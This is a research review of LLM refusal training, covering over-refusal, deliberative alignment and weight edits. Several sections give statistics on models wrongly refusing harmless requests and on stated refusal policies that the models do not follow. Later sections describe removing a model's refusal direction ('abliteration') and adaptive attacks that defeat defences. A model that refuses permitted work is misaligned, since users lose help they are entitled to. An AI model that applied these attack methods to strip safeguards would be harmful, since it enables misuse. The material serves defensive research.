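Training on policy reasoning doesn't remove all unsafe behaviour either. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applied a version of deliberative alignment to six small models, using reasoning from seven stronger teacher models. Larger teachers wrote safer replies but did not consistently produce safer students.

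They then sampled eight replies to each harmful request from the trained models. For many requests where a single sample had been unsafe, more than half of the eight replies were safe. The unsafe replies still contained reasoning, so the models hadn't skipped that step. A model like this may refuse or comply with the same request depending on which reasoning it samples, so a user who keeps trying may get an unsafe reply.

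On average, the trained model's token probabilities and internal activity were also closer to the original model's for unsafe replies than for safe ones. Deliberative training seems to have added a new way of responding without fully replacing the old one.

Pathmanathan and Huang used this resemblance to choose among the eight replies, taking the one whose internal activity differed most from the original model's. This cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, compared with taking a single reply. The same selection still cut them by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning, which hadn't removed the problem. The selection lowered scores on two general ability tests by about 8% and 11%. A developer has to run it outside the model, so someone with a downloaded copy can leave it out.

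### Stated policies and actual refusals

If models acted on policies they had learned, their descriptions of those policies should match their behavior. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* asked four models for their policy in each of 45 harm categories and then tested them in separate conversations. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1 claimed to always refuse in more than 70% of the categories. Their responses matched their stated policies only 25% and 29% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1 and 80% for the reasoning model o4-mini.

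A mismatch between a model's stated policy and its behaviour is not always dangerous. DeepSeek's stated policy was to always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but it fulfilled all ten of them, including one for a social media post promoting Hinduism. That policy was stricter than it needed to be. It is more worrying that refusals fell when the same harmful requests appeared in other wordings, styles or languages.

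| Model | Refusals, original wording | Refusals, reworded | Refusals on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 23% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 14% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 19% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 75% | 100% |

The model that reasons before answering lost 19 percentage points, while the others lost 37 to 52. But it was the worst at stating its policies, giving no usable description in 13 of the 45 categories. For hate speech, one of those 13, it replied only "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." A model can evidently refuse consistently without being able or willing to explain the rule on request.

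o4-mini's lead is hard to interpret because the model refused all the OR-Bench requests (last column), which the audit describes as harmless requests that merely look toxic. The audit ran the models through a Microsoft service whose content filter blocks some requests before they reach the model, and it counted those blocks as refusals. Some of o4-mini's apparent consistency may therefore come from the filter, and some from the model's tendency to refuse almost anything that looks suspicious.

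## Training on refusals that give reasons

A rationale that follows a refusal statement can't change the decision of a finished model, but it can change what a model learns in training. For a target reply with both parts, training lowers the sum

−log P(statement | request) − log P(rationale | request, statement)

and both terms adjust the same weights, so learning to predict the reasons could also change when the model refuses. Kim and Kim tested this idea most directly, by training copies of the same models on the same refusals with and without the reasons.

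### Three versions of the same refusals

The experiments started from four base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B), which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, so earlier safety training could not mask the effect. The training data consisted of 1,024 general instructions with helpful answers, from the Alpaca dataset, and 256 safety-related requests with refusals.

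A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrote each refusal as an explained refusal, with one refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of rationale. It then made one version with only the statement and another with only the rationale, changing as few words as possible. The statements averaged 89 characters, the rationales 361 and the explained refusals 457, so about four-fifths of an explained refusal is rationale.

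All copies of a model had the same training settings and training requests. During testing they always generated the most likely next token, and Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each reply complied.

### Compliance on jailbreak-style tests

Kim and Kim tested robustness on four sets of harmful requests. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are standard collections of harmful behaviours, WildJailbreak mixes plain requests with disguised ones modelled on real users' tactics, and SORRY-Bench covers many harm categories and phrasings. The table gives the harmful compliance rate in percent.

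| Model and training replies | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak | SORRY-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statement only | 31 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 25 |
| Llama, statement and rationale | 25 | 11 | 19 | 27 | 21 |
| Llama, rationale only | 25 | 8 | 17 | 29 | 20 |
| Mistral, statement only | 32 | 14 | 33 | 30 | 27 |
| Mistral, statement and rationale | 21 | 6 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
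| Mistral, rationale only | 20 | 5 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| Gemma, statement only | 25 | 2 | 14 | 21 | 16 |
| Gemma, statement and rationale | 18 | 4 | 14 | 19 | 14 |
| Gemma, rationale only | 19 | 4 | 10 | 19 | 13 |
| Qwen, statement only | 19 | 4 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| Qwen, statement and rationale | 19 | 5 | 19 | 20 | 16 |
| Qwen, rationale only | 19 | 5 | 15 | 19 | 15 |

Adding a rationale to the statement lowered average compliance by 4 percentage points in Llama and 11 in Mistral, and both models improved on all four sets. Gemma's average fell by 2 points, while Qwen's rose by 1. Giving reasons in the training replies can therefore make refusals more robust, but how much it helps depends heavily on the model.

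Removing the refusal statement from the explained refusals had no measurable effect, changing each model's average by at most 1 point. These results cover fixed sets of prompts, some plainly worded, so they don't show how the models would fare against an attacker who adapts to their replies.

### False refusals and discriminability

The three kinds of training reply differed much more in their effect on harmless requests. The next table shows the percentage of plain harmful requests that the models complied with and the percentage of pseudo-harmful requests that they wrongly refused, for two sets of each.

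| Model and training replies | Compliance, AdvBench | Compliance, MaliciousInstruct | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statement only | 3 | 2 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama, statement and rationale | 2 | 2 | 61 | 59 |
| Llama, rationale only | 2 | 6 | 29 | 40 |
| Mistral, statement only | 5 | 1 | 44 | 47 |
| Mistral, statement and rationale | 1 | 0 | 51 | 45 |
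| Mistral, rationale only | 4 | 6 | 25 | 23 |
| Gemma, statement only | 1 | 0 | 50 | 44 |
| Gemma, statement and rationale | 1 | 3 | 56 | 49 |
| Gemma, rationale only | 0 | 3 | 32 | 31 |
| Qwen, statement only | 1 | 0 | 69 | 49 |
| Qwen, statement and rationale | 2 | 2 | 63 | 45 |
| Qwen, rationale only | 3 | 3 | 35 | 24 |

Every model complied with plain harmful requests so rarely that almost no difference could appear. On XSTest, models trained on rationales alone refused harmless requests 18 to 34 percentage points less often than models trained on refusal statements, with or without rationales. Adding a rationale to the refusal statement didn't consistently reduce false refusals. On XSTest, they rose in three of the models and fell in Qwen.

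The rationale-only models complied slightly more often on MaliciousInstruct, most visibly in Llama and Mistral. That set has only 100 requests, so the 4-point difference in Llama amounts to four replies. When Kim and Kim used GPT-5.1 as a second judge, the rationale-only models' measured compliance was 0% to 2%, and the gap mostly vanished. The first judge's rules count vague alternatives and generic suggestions as compliance, so it may have counted replies that warned of a crime and then suggested something legal. But with 512 safety examples instead of 256, the gap returned under the first judge, with 4% to 12% compliance for rationales alone and 1% to 6% for explained refusals, so training on rationales alone may still make models slightly less safe.

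Kim and Kim don't report discriminability (d') or the response criterion (c), but their results allow a rough calculation of both for Llama, using its refusals of harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from XSTest. The last two rows are for rationales that leave out the requested act and rationales that name it.

| Llama's training replies | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' | c |
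|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 97% | 52% | 1.83 | −0.97 |
| Statement and rationale | 98% | 61% | 1.77 | −1.17 |
| Rationale only | 98% | 29% | 2.61 | −0.75 |
| Generic rationale | 97% | 34% | 2.29 | −0.73 |
| Request-specific rationale | 96% | 20% | 2.59 | −0.45 |

Adding the rationale to the statement made Llama more likely to refuse but barely changed d'. Removing the statement, leaving only the rationale, raised d' by about 0.8, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. The same change raised d' by about 0.5 in Qwen but by only 0.1 in Mistral, because Mistral's rationale-only version complied with 4% of AdvBench prompts and its explained version with 1%.

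Replacing AdvBench with the jailbreak-style averages in the same formula gives Llama a d' of 0.62 with short refusals, 0.53 with explained refusals and 1.40 with rationales alone. Llama's greater readiness to refuse can therefore account for its 4-point gain in robustness from explained refusals. Mistral's values are 0.76, 0.97 and 1.71, so its 11-point gain probably comes partly from better discrimination.

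All these values combine two test sets that the judge scored under different rules. The judge counts a reply that apologises and then helps as compliance if the request is harmful, but as a refusal if the request is harmless, even if the help is complete. One such reply to a harmless question about scoring a goal in football apologises that a language model has no physical abilities and then gives sound advice. Counting these replies as refusals probably inflates the false refusals of models that have learned to open with an apology, but Kim and Kim don't report how those models would score if the replies counted as compliance.

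One training example suggests another reason why training on rationales alone might help with harmless requests. The question is what happens if a fork is left in a microwave for five minutes. The explained refusal contains a statement declining to answer, followed by a description of sparks, burns and fire. Without the refusal statement, the description is a reasonable answer to the question. If the data contain many such cases, removing the refusal statements also means that the model is trained on fewer refusals of harmless requests.

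### Why the opening matters

The statement's effect depends on where it comes in the reply. When Kim and Kim moved it from the beginning to the end and kept the other words almost the same, false refusals on XSTest fell from 61% to 40% in Llama, 51% to 40% in Mistral, 56% to 46% in Gemma and 63% to 39% in Qwen. Putting the statement in the middle worked about as well, and compliance on the two sets of plain harmful requests stayed at 4% or less.

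A model that learns to open with the refusal has to choose between refusing and answering at the first token. Once it has written an apology, it is very likely to go on refusing. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* by starting the base model Olmo 3 7B's replies with "I'm sorry". Its refusal rate rose from 56.3% to 99.4% on unsafe XSTest requests and from 5.5% to 89.1% on safe ones. The safe requests it refused included one for help with stopping a computer program.

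A fixed opening can increase false refusals even if it doesn't express a refusal. In another version of the training data, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale. Llama's false refusals on XSTest rose from 29% to 56%, close to the 61% it reached with the refusal statement. When asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, a model trained this way thanked the user, warned that plumbing can be dangerous and recommended a professional, while a model trained on rationales alone explained how to use epoxy putty. The other three models also refused more with the fixed opening, though Qwen's increase was 11 points on XSTest and only 3 on OKTest.

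A plausible explanation is that a phrase used at the start of every safety reply comes to signal that a warning should follow. If so, varying the phrase should weaken the signal. When 15 different refusal statements replaced the original ones, Llama's false refusals on XSTest fell from 61% to 45%, and Mistral's from 51% to 37%. But Mistral's compliance on AdvBench rose from 1% to 10%, and Gemma complied with more harmful requests without improving on XSTest. In some models, varied wording thus seems to weaken refusals in general.

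The keyword experiment gives clearer evidence that models learn to refuse in response to particular words. For each of five alarming words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot), Kim and Kim trained a version of each model in which the refusal statement appeared only when the request contained that word. About 51 of the 256 safety replies included the refusal statement, and the rest gave only a rationale. They then tested each version on 50 harmless requests for each word.

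Compliance with harmless requests that contained the marked word fell in all 20 combinations of model and word, by 17 percentage points on average. Compliance with requests containing the other words fell by about 6 points. The effect was sometimes less specific to the marked word. Llama's compliance with the money requests fell from 60% to 42% whichever other word was paired with the statement, and to 36% when "money" was. Still, the harmful requests and rationales were the same each time, so the pairing of a word with the statement best explains the extra refusals.

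### What the first token reveals

Kim and Kim also measured how certain the models were about their first token. For a probability p(*v*) of each possible token *v*, the entropy is

H₁ = −Σ p(*v*) log p(*v*)

Entropy is zero when the model has only one possible opening and grows as the choice widens. On AdvBench, average entropy was 0.04 for Llama trained on explained refusals and 1.11 for Llama trained on rationales alone, equivalent to about one and three equally likely openings. The averages were 0.25 and 0.84 on the harmless XSTest requests, and 0.62 and 0.76 on ordinary instructions. The model trained on explained refusals therefore put nearly all its probability on one opening even for many requests that it should have answered.

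To find out which words in a request mattered, the researchers blanked out one token at a time and recorded the change in entropy. They inspected the results for 79 XSTest requests and 74 OKTest requests by hand. In the model trained on rationales alone, words relevant to the meaning mattered most in more than 97% of cases. In the model trained on explained refusals, such words mattered most in only 7 of the XSTest cases and 10 of the OKTest cases. In most of that model's other cases, alarming words mattered most.

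This fits the keyword results, but the comparison is less fair than it looks, because training on a fixed opening lowers entropy whether or not the model understands the request. For a model that opens refusals with an apology, the first token also largely determines whether it will refuse. A model trained on rationales can begin a warning and a helpful answer with the same word, so its first token is a much weaker indicator of whether it will refuse.

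### Reasons that name the request

To test whether the content of a rationale matters, Kim and Kim also trained models on generic and request-specific rationales, both without a refusal statement.

Request-specific rationales led to fewer false refusals than generic ones in every model. On XSTest, the false refusal rate was 20% versus 34% in Llama, 17% versus 31% in Mistral, and 28% versus 40% in both Gemma and Qwen. But harmful compliance also rose slightly in every model, by 1 or 2 percentage points on AdvBench and by 1 to 5 on MaliciousInstruct. Part of the gain therefore comes from the models refusing less overall.

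By the same rough calculation, specific rationales raised d' from 2.29 to 2.59 in Llama, but only from 2.58 to 2.64 in Gemma. As the argument for explained refusals predicts, naming the act probably helps a model learn what was wrong with a request, but only modestly. Even generic rationales led to far fewer false refusals than explained refusals, so removing the statement mattered more than making the reasons specific. Kim and Kim didn't test the generic and specific versions on the jailbreak-style sets, so the effect of specific reasons on robustness is unknown.

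### Length, order and amount of data

Rationales don't owe their advantage to their greater length, since a single sentence of reasons appears to be enough. When Kim and Kim cut each rationale to one sentence, false refusals on XSTest stayed between 26% and 31% across the four models, compared with 44% to 69% for statements alone, and harmful compliance didn't rise.

They also added "Let's think step by step" to each test request to see whether prompting a model to reason first would make up for the refusal statements in its training. It didn't, as Llama still refused 59% of XSTest prompts after training on explained refusals and 28% after training on rationales alone. A general instruction to reason gives a model no practice in judging requests, so this result is weak evidence about models trained to reason about safety.

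Training on refusal statements alone looked much worse with 2,048 safety examples than with 256. With the larger set, Llama refused 84% of the harmless XSTest requests when trained on statements alone, 65% when trained on explained refusals, and 30% when trained on rationales alone. The rates for Qwen were 80%, 66% and 46%. At this scale, adding reasons to a refusal statement reduced false refusals in both models, which the main experiment did not suggest.

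Rationales alone also gave the fewest false refusals in models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Adding a rationale to a statement had mixed effects in the largest models. On XSTest, it lowered false refusals from 62% to 50% in Llama 3.1 70B but raised them from 47% to 58% in Qwen 2.5 72B.

Rationales had an advantage even without training. When Kim and Kim placed a few example conversations in the prompt of the base Llama model, the model refused 19% of XSTest prompts if the examples gave only reasons, and 48% if they also contained refusal statements. The gap also remained when they combined the trained Llama models with two existing methods for reducing false refusals.

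General ability was about the same in most tests. One exception was Qwen's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, which was 82% after training on statements, 76% with explained refusals and 69% with rationales alone. A developer would want to know whether that drop recurs before adopting the method.

### From base models to instruction-tuned models

Companies seldom train a base model on just 256 refusals. For comparison, Kim and Kim tested the official instruction-tuned versions of their models, which behaved very differently from one another. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 7% of AdvBench requests and refused 15% of the harmless XSTest requests, which gives a d' of about 2.5. Training on rationales alone gave a similar d' but about twice as many false refusals. Mistral's official version complied with 69% of AdvBench requests. The companies haven't disclosed their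 training data, so outsiders can't tell how much any reasons in it contributed or whether adding more would help.

Chance differences between training runs also limit the comparison. Kim and Kim do not report how much their results varied across random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the training examples. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), attack success rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points in Llama and Mistral models. At the upper end of that range, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Chance could then easily explain Llama's 4-point improvement but would be unlikely to explain Mistral's 11-point improvement.

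Other training set-ups vary more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the same data and settings gave a small model a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared how often 150 small models failed on jailbreak prompts, and attribute about 19% of the variation to the seed used after pretraining. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests changed label between seeds even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most likely token. The large differences in false refusals recur across four model families and several sizes, so they are much less likely to be due to chance in a single run.

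The judge could also introduce errors because it reads the rationale along with the rest of the reply. It agreed with the correct label on 98% of 120 examples, but it was the only judge for the jailbreak-style sets. A judge that treats mentions of illegality as signs of refusal would favour rationales over bare statements. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that apologies make replies look safer to judge models, and that bias would favour the models with refusal statements. The rationale-only models matched the explained-refusal models on harmful requests even though they would not benefit from that bias.

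### The harmless requests in the training data

The harmless examples that accompany the refusals may matter as much as the reasons. Alpaca contains everyday instructions, few of which resemble a harmful request. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a model trained on such a mixture ties refusal to harmless parts of the harmful requests, because the training data never pairs those parts with a helpful answer. For example, a model trained to refuse a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents may learn to refuse requests that mention office documents.

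GPT-4o rewrote each training request to remove the harmful intent and keep the rest. A Llama 3 model with its earlier safeguards removed refused 4% of these rewritten requests before training and 71% after training on refusals mixed with Alpaca. The model refused less often when the wording differed more from the original.

Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests built from the cleaned-up versions. Measured by string matching, the refusal rate fell from 96% to 1% on school mathematics problems and from nearly 100% to 59% on a hard set of pseudo-harmful requests. The model also became somewhat less safe, with the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rising from 1.4% to 8.0%.

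López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found a similar effect with closely matched pairs of requests. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. When they added harmful and harmless requests on the same subject to the training data, the refusal rate on new pairs fell from 32.9% to 4.2% for harmless requests, but only from 91.9% to 87.7% for harmful ones. This raised d' from about 1.8 to 2.9.

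Removing the refusal statement raised Llama's d' by a smaller amount in Kim and Kim's experiment, although the tests and models differ too much for a direct ranking. Good harmless examples may well shrink the advantage of rationales, since both methods discourage a model from refusing because of a single word. An experiment that varied both the rationales and the harmless examples could settle this.

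### Explained answers to pseudo-harmful requests

Training can also teach models to put the explanation in an answer rather than a refusal. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of about 16,000 pseudo-harmful requests, which look dangerous but aren't, in 44 harm categories. One model wrote the requests, a second judged whether they were really harmful, and four others tried to answer them. A request entered the dataset only if at least one of the four refused it.

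Each target reply first sets out the safe and unsafe readings of the request, then answers the safe one in detail, explains the concerns about the unsafe one and ends with a caution. The reply gives the reasoning behind a refusal without refusing. This resembles RATIONAL's training on reasoning about harmless requests, except that here the user sees the reasons.

Zhang and colleagues trained five base models on 12,000 general examples and about 1,300 from FalseReject, and compared them with copies trained on general examples alone. The general examples came from two collections. Tulu 3 already includes refusals of harmful requests, and OpenThoughts consists of reasoning examples on general subjects. The table shows the percentage of acceptable replies from Llama 3 8B.

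| Training data | StrongREJECT (harmful) | SORRY-Bench (harmful) | OR-Bench hard set (harmless) | FalseReject test (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 99.4 | 94.7 | 44.6 | 57.4 |
| Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 99.7 | 95.6 | 64.7 | 98.8 |
| OpenThoughts | 38.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With Tulu 3, the explained answers greatly reduced false refusals and left safety about the same. With OpenThoughts, they made the model far safer, even though every FalseReject request was harmless. The model presumably applied the warnings about unsafe readings to requests that had no safe reading.

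The scoring may overstate how much better the model has become at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. It accepts safe partial compliance, in which a reply engages with the request but leaves out anything dangerous, for both kinds of request. A model that followed the fixed plan for every request could therefore score 100% on both without distinguishing them. That might still be good behaviour, and it is close to what OpenAI's safe completions aim for, but it leaves d' undefined.

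Attack success rates fell in all 11 comparisons between models trained on Tulu 3 with and without FalseReject. Most of the reductions were small. An automated method for rewriting prompts still succeeded 75.5% of the time against Qwen 2.5 7B, down from 79%, and an attack that supplies the first words of the reply succeeded 27.5% of the time, down from 33.5%. Each test used 200 harmful prompts, so any one difference of this size could be due to chance, but a small benefit is likely because the rate fell in every comparison.

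Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the same requests with plain answers that give no reasons, so some, perhaps most, of the drop in false refusals could come from training on helpful replies to harmless requests that sound alarming. The large safety gain with OpenThoughts is harder to explain that way, because plain answers to harmless requests contain no warnings that the model could carry over to harmful ones.

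## Explained refusals and edits to the model's internals

The tests of trained models so far changed only the requests. Someone with a copy of the weights can also change the model itself, and an edit that removes the refusal direction can stop it from refusing even plainly worded harmful requests. As *Bait-and-Recover* (2026) points out, a developer can hardly recall or patch copies that people have downloaded and edited, so any protection has to be in the weights at release. Some researchers think explained refusals could provide that protection.

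### Why a uniform refusal may leave a concentrated trace

Suppose a model starts nearly every refusal with "I", as in "I can't help with that". After the model reads a request it will refuse, its hidden state has to make "I" the likely next token, whether the request concerns fraud, weapons or theft. Training therefore pushes the hidden states for very different requests the same way, and a single direction can come to account for most of the difference between refusing and answering. If refusals depend on little else, removing that direction removes most of them. Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts also shift requests along this direction.

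Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gives a mathematical version of this argument. Training on a refusal that starts with the token *r* pushes the final hidden state in the direction

w_r − Σ p(*v*) w_v

Here w_v is the list of numbers the model uses to score the token *v*, and p(*v*) is the probability it currently gives that token. The first term is identical for every refusal that starts with *r*. Labunets measures how widely a set of such pushes spreads using the stable rank, which is 1 when they all lie along one line and grows as they point in more directions. For the target tokens themselves it has a simple form:

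stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common first token)

If 90% of refusals start with "I", the stable rank is about 1.1. If 16 first tokens are equally common, it is 16.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and statements that the model lacks an ability, and found that they correspond to different directions. But strengthening any of these directions led to nearly the same trade-off between refusals and false refusals. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all the kinds, with additional features that mainly affect the style of the refusal.

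### The extended-refusal study

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to spread out the trace of refusal inside a model by changing how it refuses. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing the refusal direction.) They collected 4,289 harmful prompts and had GPT-4o answer each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical rationale. In their example, the reply to a request about forging email addresses explains email spoofing, declines to help, and then mentions fraud and identity theft. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and trained three small chat models on the mixture.

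They then applied the edit to the original and retrained models, computing the refusal direction separately for each one. From many versions of the edit, they reported the one that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. They tested refusals on 550 harmful questions, with another language model as judge. The table shows results before and after the edit, separated by a slash. MMLU tests general knowledge. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

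| Model | Refusals (%) | Coherent replies (%) | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100.0 / 20.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 47.5 / 46.8 | 14.1 / 18.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, extended refusals | 100.0 / 92.7 | 100.0 / 89.1 | 46.4 / 41.8 | 16.7 / 20.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, original | 93.1 / 15.1 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 65.6 / 64.0 | 21.6 / 22.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, extended refusals | 100.0 / 90.9 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 65.0 / 64.5 | 23.7 / 25.4 |
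| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 / 13.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.9 / 59.6 | 24.1 / 24.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, extended refusals | 100.0 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 96.2 | 59.6 / 54.4 | 26.7 / 49.5 |

After the edit, the original models refused only 13.6% to 20.7% of the questions, while the retrained ones still refused 90.9% to 96.7%. The edit also did more damage to the retrained models. About 11% of the retrained Llama's replies became incoherent, and the smallest model's perplexity nearly doubled. Retraining alone had already raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points.

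The judge labelled replies as safe or unsafe, so it may have counted some incoherent replies as refusals. If the two scores describe the same replies, and every incoherent one counted as a refusal, coherent refusals would still make up about 82% to 93% of the total. With a second judge, Llama Guard 3, the refusal rates were between 89.3% and 94.6%. Both judges could also have labelled a reply safe when it gave only a general overview and never declined. Such replies would inflate the refusal rate but wouldn't necessarily be harmful.

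The paper's explanation of the result is less convincing. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between a model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. The edit reduced this distance from 112.0 to 83.3 in the original Llama but only from 74.6 to 61.0 in the retrained one, and they argue that the retrained model kept refusing because it kept the two groups apart. But the original Llama had a larger distance after the edit than the retrained model had even before it, and it refused far less often, so keeping the groups apart evidently isn't enough to make a model refuse.

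### What caused the gain

The study compares models that received thousands of extra refusals with models that didn't. It doesn't include a model trained on short refusals to the same 4,289 prompts, so some of the gain may come from more safety training. Before the edit, the extra refusal training had already raised the two Qwen models' refusal rates from about 93% to 100%.

The study also doesn't test pseudo-harmful requests. Its ordinary examples come from a version of Alpaca, and models trained with the same kind of data in other experiments made many false refusals. The retrained models may have become much more ready to refuse all kinds of requests, and some of that readiness could remain after the edit. Without false refusal rates, we can't tell how much of the refusal behavior comes from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and how much comes from a general readiness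 to refuse.

Even a comparison with short refusals wouldn't show whether the opening, the length or the content of the extended replies made the difference, because all three change at once. Some of the original models' refusals also gave reasons. In the samples that Abu Shairah and colleagues print, Llama 2 starts with "I cannot provide", calls the activity illegal or unethical, and often adds another moral point. These explanations are less detailed than those in the extended replies, and the edit still reduced the model's refusal rate from 100% to 20.7%, so a brief reason after a standard opening seems to give little protection.

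The new opening is therefore a strong candidate explanation. The extended replies start with an overview of the topic, such as email spoofing or shoplifting, so they don't share a first token. They also refuse later, so the model's hidden state just before the first token may encode less of the decision to refuse. An opening can have an effect regardless of its content, since a fixed "Thank you for asking!" also increased false refusals in Kim and Kim's experiment.

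Training copies of one model on different replies to the same prompts could separate these explanations:

- a short refusal with a fixed opening
- a short refusal with varied openings
- a fixed refusal statement, then the overview and the rationale
- the overview, then a refusal statement with no rationale
- the full extended refusal

If the second version were as robust as the last, variety would be enough to explain the robustness. If the last were more robust than the fourth, the rationale would be contributing to the robustness, provided the researchers also matched the length of the replies.

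### Varied openings without reasons

Labunets's experiments come closest to testing the second version. Labunets used a single model, OLMo 2 1B Instruct, and first checked whether training on the first token of a reply could produce the refusal direction. A small training step toward a refusal moved the model's middle-layer hidden states along that direction, and a step toward a non-refusal moved them the opposite way. For sets of 60 requests, the stable rank of these movements was about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60. This supports the idea that the effect of refusal training is concentrated in a few directions.

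In the next experiment, Labunets left the model unchanged and made nine sets of 80 harmful requests. The reference refusals supplied with the requests all began with the same token in the least varied set, and with 16 different tokens in the most varied. When the openings varied more, the hidden states were more spread out and the edit tended to remove fewer refusals. But the sets also contained different requests, which could explain some of the difference.

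The fine-tuning experiment avoids that problem. Labunets paired the same 40 chemistry questions with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens in equal proportions, and trained a separate copy of the model on each version. Because the copies learned at different speeds, Labunets compared each one at its first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. Generally, copies trained on a wider variety of first tokens had more spread-out hidden states, and the edit removed fewer of their refusals.

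The chemistry questions were harmless, so the refusals couldn't have taught the model why answering them was wrong. Varied openings therefore seem able to make refusals harder to remove even when there is no good reason to refuse. This makes it more likely that variety, rather than the ethical rationale, produced much of the gain from extended refusals. Reasons could still have a separate benefit, because Labunets never compared refusals with and without reasons.

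The evidence is also limited. With 40 questions, a single changed answer moves the refusal rate by 2.5 percentage points. The experiments cover only one small model and English prompts. Labunets left for later work any edits that remove several directions, which are the obvious response to a more spread-out trace. The test favours the attacker in one respect, because it uses the same requests to find the direction and to measure the effect of removing it. Labunets considers varied refusals alone unlikely to be a complete defence. They may also have a drawback, since varying the refusal statement made one of Kim and Kim's models comply with more plain harmful requests.

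### Edits adapted to the defence

Extended refusals held up against one kind of edit, but an attacker can try others. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes extended refusals as spreading refusal across many token positions, and argues that tests of such defences are misleading unless researchers work out the attack again for the defended model. Abu Shairah and colleagues did that, but only for edits that remove a single direction.

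None of the later defence papers considered here tested extended refusals. *Fool's Gold* discusses them only as earlier work. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) and *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also cite them but compare their own methods with other defences. The survey in *INSEP* notes that the original study tested one type of attack, with no competing defences or repeated training runs. *Bait-and-Recover* makes no direct comparison with earlier defences. The *INSEP* survey lists four defences that *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) used for comparison, and extended refusals are not among them.

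Results for other defences show why testing against one edit isn't enough. Muhamed and colleagues protected Llama 3 8B by adding a decoy, a false signal that misleads anyone looking for the refusal direction, and compared it with defences that require training. They tested standard edits, an automated search over 200 edits, and an attacker who adapts to the defended model over up to eight rounds. The table gives attack success rates for the undefended model and four of the defences.

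| Defence | Standard edits | Automated search | Adaptive attacker, worst round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | Not reported |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
| Decoy | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% (a variant with several decoys) |

ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing while its refusal direction is suppressed, did almost as well as the other defences against standard edits but gave almost no protection against the automated search. Every defence in the table failed more than half the time against the adaptive attacker. The result for extended refusals can be compared only with the first column, so their 90% refusal rate does not show how they would do in the other two.

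The result also depends on how much damage to the model an attacker will accept. *Bait-and-Recover* disguises the refusal signal in one layer and repairs it in the next. When edits could change ordinary behaviour only slightly, an automated search lowered refusal rates across four models to an average of 16.25% without the defence, but only to 71.75% with it. With a much looser limit, the defended average fell to 54%, and one model refused only 33% of harmful requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues set their limit differently, at 70% coherent replies, so the refusal rates in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

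A low rate of harmful replies can also mean that the defence has broken the model. Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences against five attacks on eight models and scored the quality of the replies as well as the harm. The refusal-alias method almost eliminated harmful replies from Gemma 2 2B, but only 17% of that model's replies answered the question. Another defence almost eliminated them from a small Llama model, which then refused 86% of harmless requests. The extended-refusal study measured coherence but didn't check whether the models still answered harmless requests that sound alarming.

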